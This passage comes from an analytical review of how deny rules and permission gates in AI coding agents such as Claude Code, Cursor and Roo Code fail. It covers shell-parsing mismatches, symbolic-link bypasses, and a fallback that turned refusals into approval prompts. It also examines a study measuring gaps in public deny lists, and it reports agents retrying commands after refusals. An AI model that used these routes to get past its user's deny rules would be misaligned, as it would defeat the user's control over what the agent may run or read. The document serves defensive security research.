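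Much less has been published about CVE-2025-58764 in Claude Code. OSV's *GHSA-qxfv-fcpc-w36x* (2025), a copy of the advisory in an open vulnerability database, attributes it to "an error in command parsing" that allowed an untrusted command to run without the confirmation prompt. The advisory's title mentions `rg`, a text search program, so the error may have been in how Claude Code checked that program's options. If so, it is less clearly a case of Claude Code and the shell splitting commands differently. To exploit the flaw reliably, an attacker had to get untrusted content into the model's context. NVIDIA's AI Red Team reported the flaw, and Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.105.

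Anthropic has been more explicit about a later repair. Ishikawa (2026) reports in *Claude Code v2.1.213 to v2.1.214 Major Updates* that, since version 2.1.214, Claude Code's permission check fails closed on one form of redirection, the shell feature that sends a command's output somewhere else. This is a form that "bash and the permission analyzer interpret differently". The same release stopped treating certain expressions for another shell, zsh, as inert text, and commands that contain them now trigger an approval prompt. Ishikawa counts nine security-related changes among the release's 47, most of them in permission checks.

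Mistral Vibe's flaw shows that a better parser is only a partial remedy. According to Cornelißen's *Coding-Agenten* (2026), Vibe used tree-sitter-bash, a parser built on a description of Bash's grammar, to divide each command into its parts before classifying them, rather than simply searching for forbidden words. The parser still identified only a harmless, approved command, because the harmful part was inside a value that looked like ordinary text. Bash turned that text back into a command while running the line.

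A static parser, which examines a line without running it, can parse the line correctly and still miss this. The gate would have to recognize every shell feature that can turn data into commands and treat each one as suspicious. Mistral fixed the flaw in version 2.25.4, and Cornelißen gives its severity as 8.8.

Roo Code has the longest public record of such mistakes. Three records from 2025 concern its automatic approval of commands:

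- INCIBE's *CVE-2025-57771* (2025) describes two pieces of shell syntax that the parser did not handle properly, which Roo Code's developers fixed in version 3.25.5. The entry also notes that automatic approval was off by default.
- INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58370* (2025) covers errors in how the parser handled variables, fixed in 3.26.0.
- OSV's *CVE-2025-65946* (2025) attributes a third bypass to a validation error involving zsh, fixed in 3.26.7.

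Version 3.54.0, released in May 2026, still had several more flaws. INCIBE's July entry describes one parsing error, and *Roo-Code 3.54.0 Auto-Approve Bypass via Shell Parser Word-Boundary Mismatch*, by the security firm VulnCheck, describes another. VulnCheck classifies it as CWE-436, "Interpretation Conflict", the standard name for the kind of failure this section describes. CVE-2026-110202 followed in October.

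Cornelißen explains that, in CVE-2026-110202, Roo Code approves a line because it appears to begin with an allowed command, while CraftedSignal, a security feed, stresses that attackers can use the flaw to run denied commands. Both descriptions are probably right, since the same misreading would make the line match the allow rule but not the deny rule. An attacker can trigger the flaw through content in a repository, but only when automatic approval is on. Roo Code's developers ended the project before the flaw became public, so there is no fixed version.

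The Cursor and Roo Code records together are fairly strong evidence that such flaws are hard to eliminate one at a time. Bash has many ways to nest, join and expand commands, and each repair in these records dealt with only some of them. The public records don't show whether each later flaw had been in the code all along or came in with a new release, but the effect on users at the time was the same.

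### The April 2026 fault in Claude Code

*Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026) describes a different kind of fault, in which the gate detected that its check was incomplete. When a compound command had more than a fixed number of parts, Claude Code showed the user a general permission prompt without first checking the parts against the deny rules. Adversa AI, a firm that tests AI systems for weaknesses, reported the fault in April 2026 after studying Claude Code's leaked source code.

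Adversa ran two tests with a deny rule against `curl`. When the agent proposed `curl` by itself, Claude Code refused. When `curl` came at the end of a very long chain of do-nothing commands, Claude Code displayed a prompt stating that the chain had too many parts "to safety-check individually", and ran `curl` if the user agreed to proceed.

Anthropic's engineers set the limit because checking very long commands part by part had frozen the interface, according to an internal ticket described by Adversa. A comment in the code called the prompt a safe default because the program could not prove the command was safe. This is sensible for a command that no rule covers, but a user who has written a deny rule has already decided, and the fallback made them decide again. People rarely type long chains, but an attacker who can influence the agent can request one, for instance in a project's build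 instructions.

Adversa describes the deny rules as "silently bypassed" and says that the user gets no warning, but its own second test contradicts this for interactive use. The user saw a prompt before anything ran, with a notice that the check was incomplete. The prompt did not mention that the chain contained a command the user had forbidden. This omission is serious because the user would have had to find one command near the end of a long and mostly dull chain. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers failed to refuse a dangerous command that was much easier to see.

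The consequences for unattended runs are less certain. Adversa says that automated environments approve such prompts, but both of its published tests used a prompt that a person could answer. A small test by Ishikawa suggests that approval is not automatic. Ishikawa ran Claude Code without an interactive session and asked it to write two files, only one of which an allow rule covered. Claude Code created only that file; it would normally have asked for permission to create the other. The evidence is indirect, because the test used a later version and involved file writes instead of shell commands, but it fits a design in which a question that nobody can answer counts as a refusal.

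If the gate replaced a refusal with a prompt and `bypassPermissions` mode then skipped the prompt, nothing would stop the command. Adversa did not publish a test of this combination. Anthropic reports a related error in the notes for version 2.1.98, released on 9 April. Before that version, some compound commands could get past prompts that Claude Code was meant to force even in auto mode and `bypassPermissions` mode. The people most exposed to the April fault were therefore probably those who had turned off prompts and kept a deny list as their only protection.

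Adversa's explanation of the fault is weaker than its demonstration. The frozen interface is a sufficient explanation, but Adversa claims in its headline that the security checks "cost too many tokens", the units of text for which AI companies charge, and predicts that cost pressure will lead vendors to skip more checks. Comparing a command with a list of patterns is ordinary computation on the user's machine and doesn't require a language model. Adversa acknowledges as much when it recommends running the deny rules before the limit applies, because such matching takes little computation.

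Adversa also reports that the leaked code contained a newer parser, based on tree-sitter, that was not active in public versions. It checked deny rules before falling back to a prompt, and that order would have prevented this fault. Mistral Vibe's flaw is a reason to doubt that switching parsers would add much protection beyond that.

It is unclear whether version 2.1.90 fixed the fault. In an update dated 4 April, Adversa wrote that Anthropic had "seemingly fixed" it in that release, and quoted a phrase from the release notes about "deny-rule degradation" when parsing fails. But that phrase comes from a changelog entry about the PowerShell tool, and Adversa had tested Bash commands. The notes for 2.1.90 don't mention a repair to the limit for Bash, though Anthropic may have made one without listing it.

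What the changelog does show is that deny rules were failing in several other ways at about the same time. Five releases between 1 and 17 April 2026 each repaired at least one:

| Version | Date | What could happen before the release |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1.90 | 1 April | A deny rule for PowerShell could weaken when parsing failed |
| 2.1.98 | 9 April | A Bash deny rule could become a prompt for some piped commands, in which one command's output feeds the next |
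| 2.1.101 | 10 April | A user's hook that asked for approval could turn a refusal into a prompt |
| 2.1.110 | 15 April | A hook could change a request without a new check against the deny rules |
| 2.1.113 | 17 April | A deny rule could miss a command behind certain wrappers |

In at least two of these, as in Adversa's case, the tool asked for approval of a command that the user had told it to refuse. This fault is easy to miss in testing because the tool still appears cautious. Users can now remove much of the danger by turning on a setting, added by Anthropic on 6 November 2026, that makes Claude Code deny any call that would otherwise wait for a person's approval.

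### How far the cases can be compared and counted

The severity scores in the first table are a poor guide to which flaw was worst. CVE-2026-22708, Cursor's flaw with shell built-ins, has at least three scores. GitHub, which published the CVE record, gave it 7.2. Tenable's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026) lists 9.2, and *CVE-2026-22708* from CERT.hr, Croatia's national computer emergency team, lists 9.8.

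The first two scores use CVSS 4.0 and rate every feature of the flaw itself the same way. GitHub's score is two points lower only because it also takes into account that nobody had reported an exploit. Pillar Security published its account of the flaw on the same day, so the lower score may have quickly become outdated. The 9.8 score uses the older CVSS 3.1 and rates the attack as simple to carry out, while the other two rate it as complex.

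Similar flaws can also receive very different scores. The two parsing flaws in Cursor's allow list both let an unapproved command run behind an approved one, but the first has a score of 6.4 and HiddenLayer gave the second 9.8. Claude Code's CVE-2025-58764 and Cursor's built-ins flaw both depend on hostile content reaching the agent. The Claude Code flaw got its 8.7 partly because the scorer judged that the attack needed no special circumstances, while GitHub judged that an attack on the Cursor flaw did need them.

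These cases show that causes of deny rule failures, especially interpretation mismatches, occur in products people use and sometimes recur after a repair. Interpretation mismatches appear in tools from several unrelated developers. The cases can't show how often deny rules fail in ordinary work, because none of the reports measures how many commands the rules should have stopped or how many of those got through.

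The number of CVE records depends heavily on who was looking and what they could see, so counting them doesn't solve the problem. Adversa found the April fault after Claude Code's source leaked, and the five changelog entries on deny rules have no CVE numbers. Roo Code's long record may reflect a weak parser, close attention from researchers, or both. The class assigned to a flaw also varies. VulnCheck filed one of Roo Code's mismatches as an interpretation conflict, but NVD lists Cursor's command-substitution flaw as command injection, so a search for either class would miss the other flaw.

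A published bypass also does not mean that anyone has been attacked. MITRE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026), the full CVE record for the built-ins flaw, includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA found no known exploitation and judged that attackers could not readily automate the attack, although a successful one could give them total control of the affected software. It made that assessment within an hour of the record's publication, too early to know whether attackers would exploit the flaw later.

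## Published failures of file deny rules

A deny rule for a file can fail because the agent requests files by path, and several paths can lead to the same file. Blocking `secrets.txt` is therefore harder than it looks, even though it is a single file. Command rules have a similar weakness, because there are many ways to delete a folder and a list will probably miss some. Multiple paths to the same file are the remaining one of the four causes of failure, and Anthropic has published two advisories about this problem in Claude Code.

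Some alternative paths are easy to handle. For example, a path can start from the top of the disk or from the current folder, and a program can convert one form into the other by rearranging the text. Symbolic links are harder because the text of a path doesn't show whether it contains one.

### How symbolic links work, and how to check them

A symbolic link holds only another path. When a program opens the link, the operating system opens the file at that path. People use links for ordinary reasons, such as sharing one configuration file between projects or keeping an old path working after a file is moved.

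Suppose a developer denies access to `secrets.txt`, but the project also contains a link called `example.txt` that points to it. If the agent requests `example.txt`, a check that compares only the text of the path with the rule finds no match and approves the request. The operating system then follows the link and opens `secrets.txt`.

A correct check takes three steps:

1. Resolve the requested path, which means finding out where it really leads. The check has to follow every link, including any in the folders along the way.
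2. Compare the result with the deny rule.
3. Open the file that the check approved, and not whatever the original path leads to by then.

The third step matters because resolving a path and opening a file are separate requests to the operating system, and another program can act between them. Suppose `example.txt` links to a harmless file when the gate checks it. If another program then redirects the link to `secrets.txt`, the tool gets the secrets when it opens `example.txt`. The check was correct when the gate made it, but was out of date by the time the tool opened the file. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The gap is usually tiny, but it could last minutes if a coding agent checks a path and then waits for the user to answer a prompt.

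One remedy is to open the file first, use the operating system to identify which file was opened, and apply the rule to that file before reading anything. Another is to check the path again when opening the file, as Claude Code's file tools do.

### The two advisories for Claude Code

MITRE's *Claude Code* (2025) is the official record of the first flaw, CVE-2025-59829. Before version 1.0.120, Claude Code "failed to account for symlinks" when it applied deny rules, so if it had access to a symlink to a denied file, it could access the file too.

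CVE-2026-25724 followed four months later. According to MITRE's *Claude Code Has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026), Claude Code versions before 2.1.7 "failed to strictly enforce deny rules" when they reached a file through a symbolic link. The record's example of a denied file is `/etc/passwd`, which lists the user accounts on a Unix machine.

| | CVE-2025-59829 | CVE-2026-25724 |
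|---|---|---|
| Advisory published | 3 October 2025 | 6 February 2026 |
| Fixed version | 1.0.120, released 19 September 2025 | 2.1.7, released 14 January 2026 |
| Stated effect | Claude Code could "access" the denied file | Claude Code could "read" the denied file |
| Class | CWE-61 (following symbolic links) | CWE-61 and CWE-285 (improper authorization) |
| CVSS 4.0 score | 2.3, low | 2.3, low |
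| CVSS 3.1 score | 6.5, medium | 7.5, high |

GitHub assigned both scores of 2.3. NVD's *CVE-2025-59829 Detail* (2025) and NVD's *CVE-2026-25724 Detail* (2026) show no separate CVSS 4.0 score from NIST, the US standards agency that runs the database. The two ratings are nearly identical. In both, the attack requires particular circumstances and some user involvement, and causes a slight loss of confidentiality and integrity. The second also lists a slight loss of availability, which is odd because the record describes the flaw only as a way to read a file.

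Scores under the older standard are much higher. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) lists 6.5 for the first flaw. Enginsight's *CVE-2025-59829* attributes that score to NIST, and according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025), it appeared three weeks after publication. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) lists 7.5 for the second flaw. Both scores rate the loss of confidentiality as high and record no other harm. They differ by a point only because the first is for an attack that requires the user to do something, and the second is for one that doesn't. The descriptions don't explain this difference, so the higher score is not evidence that the second flaw was worse.

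A score of 2.3 seems too low for someone who has written a rule to keep the agent from seeing a password file. Freitag, a developer who tested Claude Code's permissions in 2025, gives keeping regulated data off Anthropic's servers as one reason to write such a rule, and in that case the harm is done as soon as the agent reads the file. But 7.5 looks too high, because an outside attacker still has to get the contents off the machine, and the user has to run the agent where a suitable link exists. CISA knew of no exploitation of either flaw when the records came out.

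Terra Security discovered the second flaw while testing the documented feature for excluding sensitive files. The deny rule failed because of a conventional mistake in handling links, of the kind Garfinkel described in 2003, and Anthropic fixed it by changing the code. Terra Security's *When AI Becomes the Attack Surface* contrasts the flaw with "conventional exploits that target code flaws" and argues that it works through meaning, because an attacker can write content that steers the agent towards a file. This describes how an attacker might get the agent to open the link, but it doesn't explain why the rule failed, since the rule was supposed to apply whatever the agent had been led to do.

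### Whether the second flaw was the first one again

Deny rules in Claude Code therefore failed on symbolic links twice in four months, and Anthropic released a repair each time. The second flaw may have been a regression, in which a later change undid the first repair. Alternatively, the first repair may have covered only some links. Or it may have worked in one part of the program while another part read files without the same check.

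Probably nobody recorded when the second flaw began, so the list of affected versions doesn't show whether it was a regression. GitLab gives "all versions before 2.1.7", which includes 1.0.120 and every later release that should have had the first repair. Taken literally, this rules out a regression, because the second flaw would already have existed when Anthropic fixed the first. But GCVE's *GHSA-4Q92-RFM6-2CQX* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's advisory, gives the starting version as 0. OSV's *GHSA-66m2-gx93-v996* (2025) has the same entry for the first flaw and labels it "Unknown introduced version".

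The wording is a weaker clue. "Failed to account for symlinks" suggests that Claude Code had no check for symlinks, while "failed to strictly enforce" suggests that it had a check with a gap, which would fit an incomplete fix or an unprotected part of the program. But a few words in a short advisory can't support much inference, especially since the writer may not have had the earlier advisory in mind.

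Terra Security's demonstration, however, slightly favours a regression or an unprotected part of the program over an incomplete repair. It used a link that led straight to a denied file, which is the simplest case and the one the first advisory describes. An incomplete repair would more likely have missed an unusual case. But Terra Security doesn't mention the first CVE or give the version it tested.

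The code and release notes don't resolve the question either. Miggo's *CVE-2025-59829* reports that a search for the code behind the first repair failed because the public repository had no tags for any 1.x version. Anthropic's release notes for 1.0.120 and 2.1.7 each list a security repair, but both concern rules for shell commands, and neither set of notes mentions symbolic links. The notes do show that Anthropic was changing the deny rules between the two repairs. In November 2025, for instance, it converted an older kind of ignore pattern into deny rules, but nothing connects that change to the second flaw.

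Whether installing 1.0.120 promptly protected people from the second flaw depends on what caused it. They were still exposed if the first repair was incomplete, but if a later change undid it, they were safe until an update brought the problem back.

Version 2.1.7 left a related gap open, which Anthropic closed in version 2.1.268. In the two CVEs, the link was in the path that the agent requested, but in this gap it was in the path that the user had written in the deny rule. On macOS, `/etc` is a link to `/private/etc`, so if a Mac user denied `/etc/passwd`, the example in the second advisory, the rule still had a gap after they installed 2.1.7. A complete check has to resolve links in the rule's path as well as the requested path.

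### Which programs a file rule covers

Even if Claude Code resolves every path correctly, a file deny rule can only affect requests that Claude Code checks against it. Claude Code can read a file with its own Read tool or by starting another program from the shell. In the second case, the operating system runs the program with the user's permissions and does not apply the deny rule.

Freitag encountered this difference in August 2025. A rule against reading `.env` stopped the Read tool, but the agent could still read the file through the shell if the user approved the command. Some commands needed no approval because Claude Code treated them as read-only, and in version 1.0.85 one of these displayed the contents of a denied file without a prompt. When Freitag repeated the test in October with version 2.0.22, Claude Code detected the denied file in the command and asked for approval before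 running it. This was an improvement, though the user had written the rule to refuse access outright.

Anthropic now documents much wider coverage:

| How Claude Code might reach the file | Does a `Read` deny rule apply? |
|---|---|
| Its own Read tool | Yes |
| Its search tools, Grep and Glob | Yes, as a "best-effort attempt" |
| A file the user mentions in a prompt, or text shared by a connected code editor | Yes, also as a best effort |
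| A pasted path to an image | Yes, since 2.1.290 |
| Its Edit and Write tools | Yes; for Write, since 2.1.228 |
| Its tool for editing notebooks | No; this needs a separate `Edit` rule |
| A shell command that Claude Code recognises and that names the file | Yes |
| Shell redirection that feeds the file into a command | Yes, since 2.1.257 |
| A shell command that searches a whole folder without naming the file | No |
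| A script that opens the file itself | No |

The version numbers in the table suggest that Anthropic has extended the check one route at a time. This makes it more plausible that the second symbolic-link flaw was in a part of the program that the first repair didn't cover, although it isn't direct evidence. The documentation that Freitag quoted in 2025 already contained the phrase "best-effort attempt".

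The shell is the hardest route to cover. The Read tool receives the path in its own field, so the gate can check it directly. For a shell command, the gate must first identify the program and work out which words are file names, so a file rule also depends on interpreting command text. Claude Code already checked the paths given to the standard commands for copying and moving files, but on 9 November 2026 Anthropic had to extend those checks to commands that identify the same programs by their location on disk.

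For scripts, which can open a file that the command never names, Anthropic refers users to the sandbox.

### What the documentation promises about links

According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks deny rules against both the requested path and the file it leads to, both for its file tools and for files that enter the conversation in other ways, such as when a user mentions a file in a prompt or Claude Code rereads one that has changed on disk.

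The rules for writing are stricter in that the Edit and Write tools refuse any path that is itself a symbolic link, even when no deny rule matches, and direct the agent to the link's target. The agent then has to make a new request using the file's real name. A write can still pass through a link if one of the folders in the path is a link, or if a shell command does the writing. If such a write would land outside the agent's working folders, Claude Code doesn't approve it automatically in the mode that otherwise accepts edits. In auto mode, it asks the user unless an allow rule approves the write, and the prompt shows the file's real location.

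These promises help only if the rule names the right file, and Claude Code's path syntax makes mistakes easy. A path that starts with a single slash is normally absolute, meaning it starts at the top of the disk. In a Claude Code rule, an absolute path needs two slashes, and a path with one slash is relative to a folder that depends on which settings file contains the rule. For example, `Read(/secrets/**)` in a user's personal settings protects a `secrets` folder inside Claude Code's own configuration folder, not one in the user's project.

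A deny rule can also look correct but have no effect. Claude Code accepts `Write(docs/**)` as a deny rule but never applies it, because it checks file access only against `Edit` and `Read` rules. The folder stays unprotected unless an `Edit` or `Read` rule also covers it. A `.claudeignore` file has no effect either, though a developer might expect it to work like other tools' ignore files. No update will correct these rules for the user. The simplest way to find such a rule is to ask the agent to open a harmless file that the rule should block.

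## How often deny lists in real projects leave gaps

Asking the agent to try a forbidden action shows whether a rule works for that action, but it doesn't reveal other commands with the same effect, because the user has to think of those first. *CMDNEEDLE* (Chen and Lin, 2026), another version of *One Goal, Many Commands*, automated the search for such commands and applied it to 1,709 deny lists from public projects. Depending on the operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists that blocked one way of performing it left another open.

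Chen and Lin provide the best available measurement of how complete people's deny lists are. Their percentages are easy to misread because they depend heavily on how the researchers decided what each list was for.

### Which lists the study covers

Chen and Lin searched GitHub for deny lists in projects' settings files. They found them in 24,453 repositories for Claude Code, 1,253 for OpenCode and 142 for Codex, whose command rules were new and still experimental. To limit the running time, they took a random 1,000 of the Claude Code repositories. The lists they analysed contain 13,332 rules. (The repository counts add up to 2,395 after the cap, so nearly 700 evidently dropped out before the analysis.)

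Claude Code accounts for about 95% of the repositories the researchers found but, because of the cap, at most 59% of the lists they analysed. The overall percentages therefore apply to the sample, not to all deny lists on GitHub. The projects use 152 programming languages, and most have only a few stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Many are probably personal experiments whose owners gave security little thought.

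A public sample also misses the rules that people keep on their own machines. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), personal overrides and user-wide settings are in files that developers don't commit to the repository. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) explains that Claude Code applies the rules from all its settings files together. A developer's personal rules may therefore close a gap in the project's list, but nobody has measured how often this happens. Chen and Lin left out GitHub's Copilot CLI and Google's Antigravity because users of those tools set their deny lists outside the project folder.

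### How ShellSieve finds a gap

The program that Chen and Lin built has two names, ShellSieve and CMDNEEDLE, in different versions of their paper. Take the earlier invented example of a list that blocks `peek` and `leaf` but omits `tally`, which can also print a file. ShellSieve would find the gap in four steps:

1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the documentation for `tally` and proposes arguments with which it might print a file. The documentation includes any entry in GTFOBins, a community catalogue of ordinary programs that attackers can misuse.
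2. ShellSieve creates a file containing a random token and runs the proposed command on it in a sandbox. If the token appears in the output, `tally` can print files.
3. If the token doesn't appear, the model gets the error messages and revises its proposal. It has up to five rounds to get the command right.
4. ShellSieve puts the commands named in the deny list through the same procedure, which establishes that the list blocks `peek` from printing a file. `tally` can do the same thing and no rule matches it, so the list has a gap.

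ShellSieve tests seven file operations in this way: reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying a file, and changing its permissions or its owner. Each operation has its own check. For deletion, the file must be gone afterwards. For a permission change, the file starts with different permissions from the ones requested, so a command that does nothing can't pass. ShellSieve examines the commands in the standard program folders of the reference machine, a Debian 13.5 Linux image.

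Running the commands is the strongest part of the design. If a model invents an option that doesn't exist, the command fails the check, so the reported gaps are all commands that performed the operation on the test machine. The checks deliberately ignore warnings and error codes. The reading check looks only for the token, so a command that can print only part of a file presumably passes too, which is the right standard for a file of passwords.

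The whole evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model fees. An attacker could easily spend as much to examine one project's published list.

### Gaps by operation, popularity and tool

For each operation, Chen and Lin took the lists that block at least one command that performs it, then calculated what share of them failed to block another such command. More lists covered deletion than any other operation. Each calculation leaves out the lists that block none of the operation's commands, so neither 69.0% nor 98.6% is a share of all 1,709 lists.

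Lists from popular projects were not much safer. Chen and Lin divided the repositories into three tiers by number of stars, and in every tier, at least 44.4% of lists were incomplete for each operation. Projects with at least 1,000 stars had the lowest share of incomplete lists for four of the seven operations. But this tier contains only 11 lists, and four incomplete lists out of nine would give 44.4%. The sample is too small to show whether well-known projects write better lists.

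Results were similar across Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. For every operation, at least 46.2% of each tool's deny lists were incomplete, and no tool was consistently better than the others.

Chen and Lin also counted how many more commands each incomplete list would have to name to block an operation fully:

| Operation | Fewest missing | Average missing | Most missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 200 | 217 | 222 |
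| Write to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Create a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Delete a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copy a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Change permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Change owner or group | 7 | 11 | 12 |

Closing every gap in a list at once would take 180 additional commands on average, and 603 in the worst case.

The row for reading is the most discouraging, since every incomplete list was missing at least 200 entries. For changing permissions, the average list needed only three more, which a developer could add in a minute. The headline percentages don't show this difference because they count a list as incomplete if it misses even one command.

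The average of 217 probably counts some programs more than once. In another analysis, Chen and Lin sorted commands by whether they can perform one of the seven operations or several, and found only 144 in total. The 217 may include different ways of using the same command. If so, a developer could block reading with fewer than 217 rules by denying whole programs, but would also lose the harmless uses of those programs.

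### Why the lists have gaps

Chen and Lin tested three explanations, which they call ignorance, versatility and a semantic gap. They accept the first two and reject the third. The two they accept are plausible, but the tests are weaker than the paper suggests.

If gaps come from ignorance, meaning that authors omit commands they have never heard of, obscure commands should be gaps more often than well-known ones. Chen and Lin measured how well known a command is by its rank in the Debian Popularity Contest, a survey of what Debian users install. They then used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to predict from the rank whether a command is a gap. The probability rose as commands became more obscure, most steeply for reading, writing and creating files. The lowest p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong,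 was about one in a million.

The paper is inconsistent about deletion. It first states that popularity has essentially no effect there, then that the probability rises with popularity for all seven operations. It also reports only the lowest p-value, which gives little information about the weaker results.

A more basic problem is that Chen and Lin count a command as a gap if it gets past "any" of the lists. If that means at least one list, almost every command that can read a file will qualify, because there are hundreds of lists. The curve would then mostly show which commands can read files, not which ones list authors forgot. Even without this problem, the result would fit another explanation. Agents mostly use a small set of common commands, so an author worried about accidents might reasonably list only those.

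Versatility means that authors know about a command but leave it off the list because it has other uses. Commands that can perform several of the seven operations were gaps in a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that can perform only one. A Mann-Whitney test, which compares how two groups rank, gives *p* = 0.006. The effect size, Cliff's delta, is 0.30, which is small on the scale that Chen and Lin cite. It means that if someone picked one command at random from each group, the more versatile one would be a gap in more lists about 65% of the time, counting ties as half.

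Part of the difference comes from how gaps are counted. A command that can both read and copy files can be a gap in lists that block reading and in lists that block copying, so it would turn up more often even if authors had left commands out at random. The test doesn't show that anyone omitted a command on purpose. The earlier example of Python, which agents need for ordinary work, is a better argument that versatility matters.

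The semantic gap is the idea that people writing deny lists miss a command because its apparent purpose hides its ability to perform the operation they want to block. Chen and Lin tested this with the TLDR pages, a community collection of short summaries of each command's most common uses. If hidden abilities were the main problem, gaps should be more common among commands whose summaries don't mention the operation, but they were less common. Across all operations, 5.7% of these commands were gaps, compared with 40.1% of the commands whose summaries do mention the operation. For reading, the figures were 15.3% and 45.0%.

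Chen and Lin reject the hypothesis on this basis and conclude that most of the overlooked commands have openly documented abilities. But a higher rate of gaps among documented commands doesn't mean that they account for most of the gaps. If a machine had 100 commands whose summaries mention reading files and 500 whose summaries don't, the measured rates would give 45 gaps in the first group and about 77 in the second. Commands whose summaries mention reading files are also much more likely to be able to read them. A fairer test would include only commands that can perform an operation and compare how often deny lists omit the documented ones with how often they omit the obscure ones.

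The result is still useful in practice, because one person could find a good number of the gaps in an afternoon by reading short summaries.

Lists written by experts also have gaps. In auto mode, Claude Code has a built-in list of programs that can run arbitrary code. The classifier must review any use of these programs, even if a user's allow rule covers them. Chen and Lin found that the list omitted at least one standard program with the same ability, and reported this to Anthropic. Because the list only limits allow rules, the omission mainly affects people whose allow rules cover that program.

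### Reasons the figures may be too low

Chen and Lin call their results a lower bound. The search covers only the uses the model proposes, and a better search would find more gaps. They also required each command to do the job alone, so ShellSieve doesn't look for combinations of commands.

The choice of machine probably lowers the count further. Chen and Lin say the Debian image provides what a developer would have on a typical Linux laptop, but a working developer usually has more, including compilers, package managers and project-specific tools, some of which can also read or change files.

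ShellSieve also doesn't count the commands that get through because of parsing and path errors in real tools.

Chen and Lin also left out network operations, because testing them would have required simulated servers. The results therefore don't show how well deny lists prevent an agent from sending data to an outside server, which is often how a password the agent has read gets stolen.

Finally, Chen and Lin count a list as incomplete only if it blocks some ways of performing an operation but misses others. If a list doesn't block deletion at all, for example, they assume that the omission was deliberate. They needed a cutoff, but some of those omissions are surely mistakes.

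### Reasons the figures may be less alarming than they look

Most importantly, Chen and Lin had to guess developers' intentions from their rules. They have no separate category for running code, so they count a list meant to prevent it as an attempt to block file operations such as deletion and creation. Suppose a developer denies one scripting language because the agent keeps writing scripts in it. Because the language can delete files, Chen and Lin would count the list as an attempt to block deletion. They would then classify it as incomplete because the ordinary delete command still works, even though the developer may have wanted it to.

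Chen and Lin don't estimate how many lists they misclassify this way, and they acknowledge that finding out what list authors intended would take in-depth interviews. Until someone conducts them, the percentages are an upper estimate of how many authors wrote lists that don't do what they intended, even though they are a lower estimate of how many lists have a gap by the formal definition.

A command that the deny list misses also won't necessarily run, since an approval prompt, a file rule or a sandbox may still stop it. ShellSieve checks only command rules, so it could count a project's deny list as incomplete even if the project has all three safeguards.

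The study also does not measure whether an agent would ever use a gap, because no agent takes part in the experiment. ShellSieve queries a model about what each command can do, which is a different task from fixing a bug and having a command refused along the way.

*Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents on machines with strict system restrictions and provides some evidence of what agents do after a refusal. Under the strictest policy, 675 of 2,051 trials hit at least one block. Trials that hit the block on network access averaged 10.5 refusals each, compared with 1.4 for blocks on privileged actions. Some of the repeats may come from programs that automatically retry a download, and these were system restrictions, not deny lists. Still, an agent that keeps trying is more likely to try a command that its user's deny list omits than one that stops after the first refusal.

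Chen and Lin assume an attacker who can dictate the agent's commands. The share of deny lists vulnerable to such an attacker may well be higher than their figures. Their study does not estimate how likely a list is to fail in the next year of ordinary work.

### Tests of tools are a different measurement

Adversa AI's June 2026 survey, *GuardFall*, reported that attackers could get past the command protection in ten of eleven open-source agents, but only three of those ten had a pattern-matching guard that failed outright. The survey did not measure the same thing as Chen and Lin.

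Adversa tested whether products' own protections work, and one flaw of this kind can affect everyone who uses that version in the same way. *ParseGap* also tests products, and it compares eight tools under similar policies using rule lists written for the study. Chen and Lin instead examined lists that users had written and assumed the tool itself had no flaws, so each of their results applies to one project.

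A flaw in the tool can let a denied command run even when the deny list is complete, and fixing that flaw won't block commands that are missing from the list.

### Other evidence since June 2026

No one seems to have independently replicated Chen and Lin's study. They wrote that the code and data would follow later, so an outside group would have had to rebuild much of the work. Later papers have mostly repeated the headline range, sometimes inaccurately. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a review of 39 papers, says the figure varies with the "bypass class", but it varies with the operation. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, cites the range as a measure of how fragile deny lists are in general, without mentioning that each percentage covers only the lists that block a particular operation.

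Rashidi observes that the enforcement mechanisms in the review all assume a reliable policy author, and that none deals with mistakes in writing the policy.

The closest thing to independent confirmation is a single case, which Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, describes in detail. Roy, at the University of Iowa, uses a coding agent on software that simulates fluid flow. Some of its files contain unpublished or licensed models, and Roy wanted to keep the agent from reading them. The deny list had to protect just two paths. It began with 14 rules and reached 586 five weeks later:

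| Stage | Rules | Distinct command names | New names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 14 | 10 | – |
| First revision | 488 | 128 | 118 |
| Second revision | 540 | 141 | 13 |
| Third revision | 556 | 145 | 4 |
| Fourth revision | 586 | 145 | 0 |

Roy's final list has 145 command names, which is in the same range as Chen and Lin's estimates for reading, although Roy used a different machine and method. The number of new names was falling, which could mean that the list was nearly complete or, equally, that Roy was running out of ideas. Roy identifies ways to reach the files that the permission rules still don't cover.

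The fourth revision shows a cause of gaps that Chen and Lin didn't test. Roy already knew about all the commands involved and didn't want to leave them available. Fifteen of them had rules for the protected folder but not for the single protected file. The script that generated the rules kept a separate list of commands for each, and nothing checked that the lists agreed. In a list of hundreds of rules, bookkeeping errors are likely and hard to spot by reading.

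Long lists also block legitimate work. Over seven weeks, Roy's transcripts recorded 64 refusals. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands in one line and only one contained a protected name, but the tool refused the whole line. Roy searched the transcripts only for refusals, so the count doesn't show how often the agent reached a protected file through a gap.

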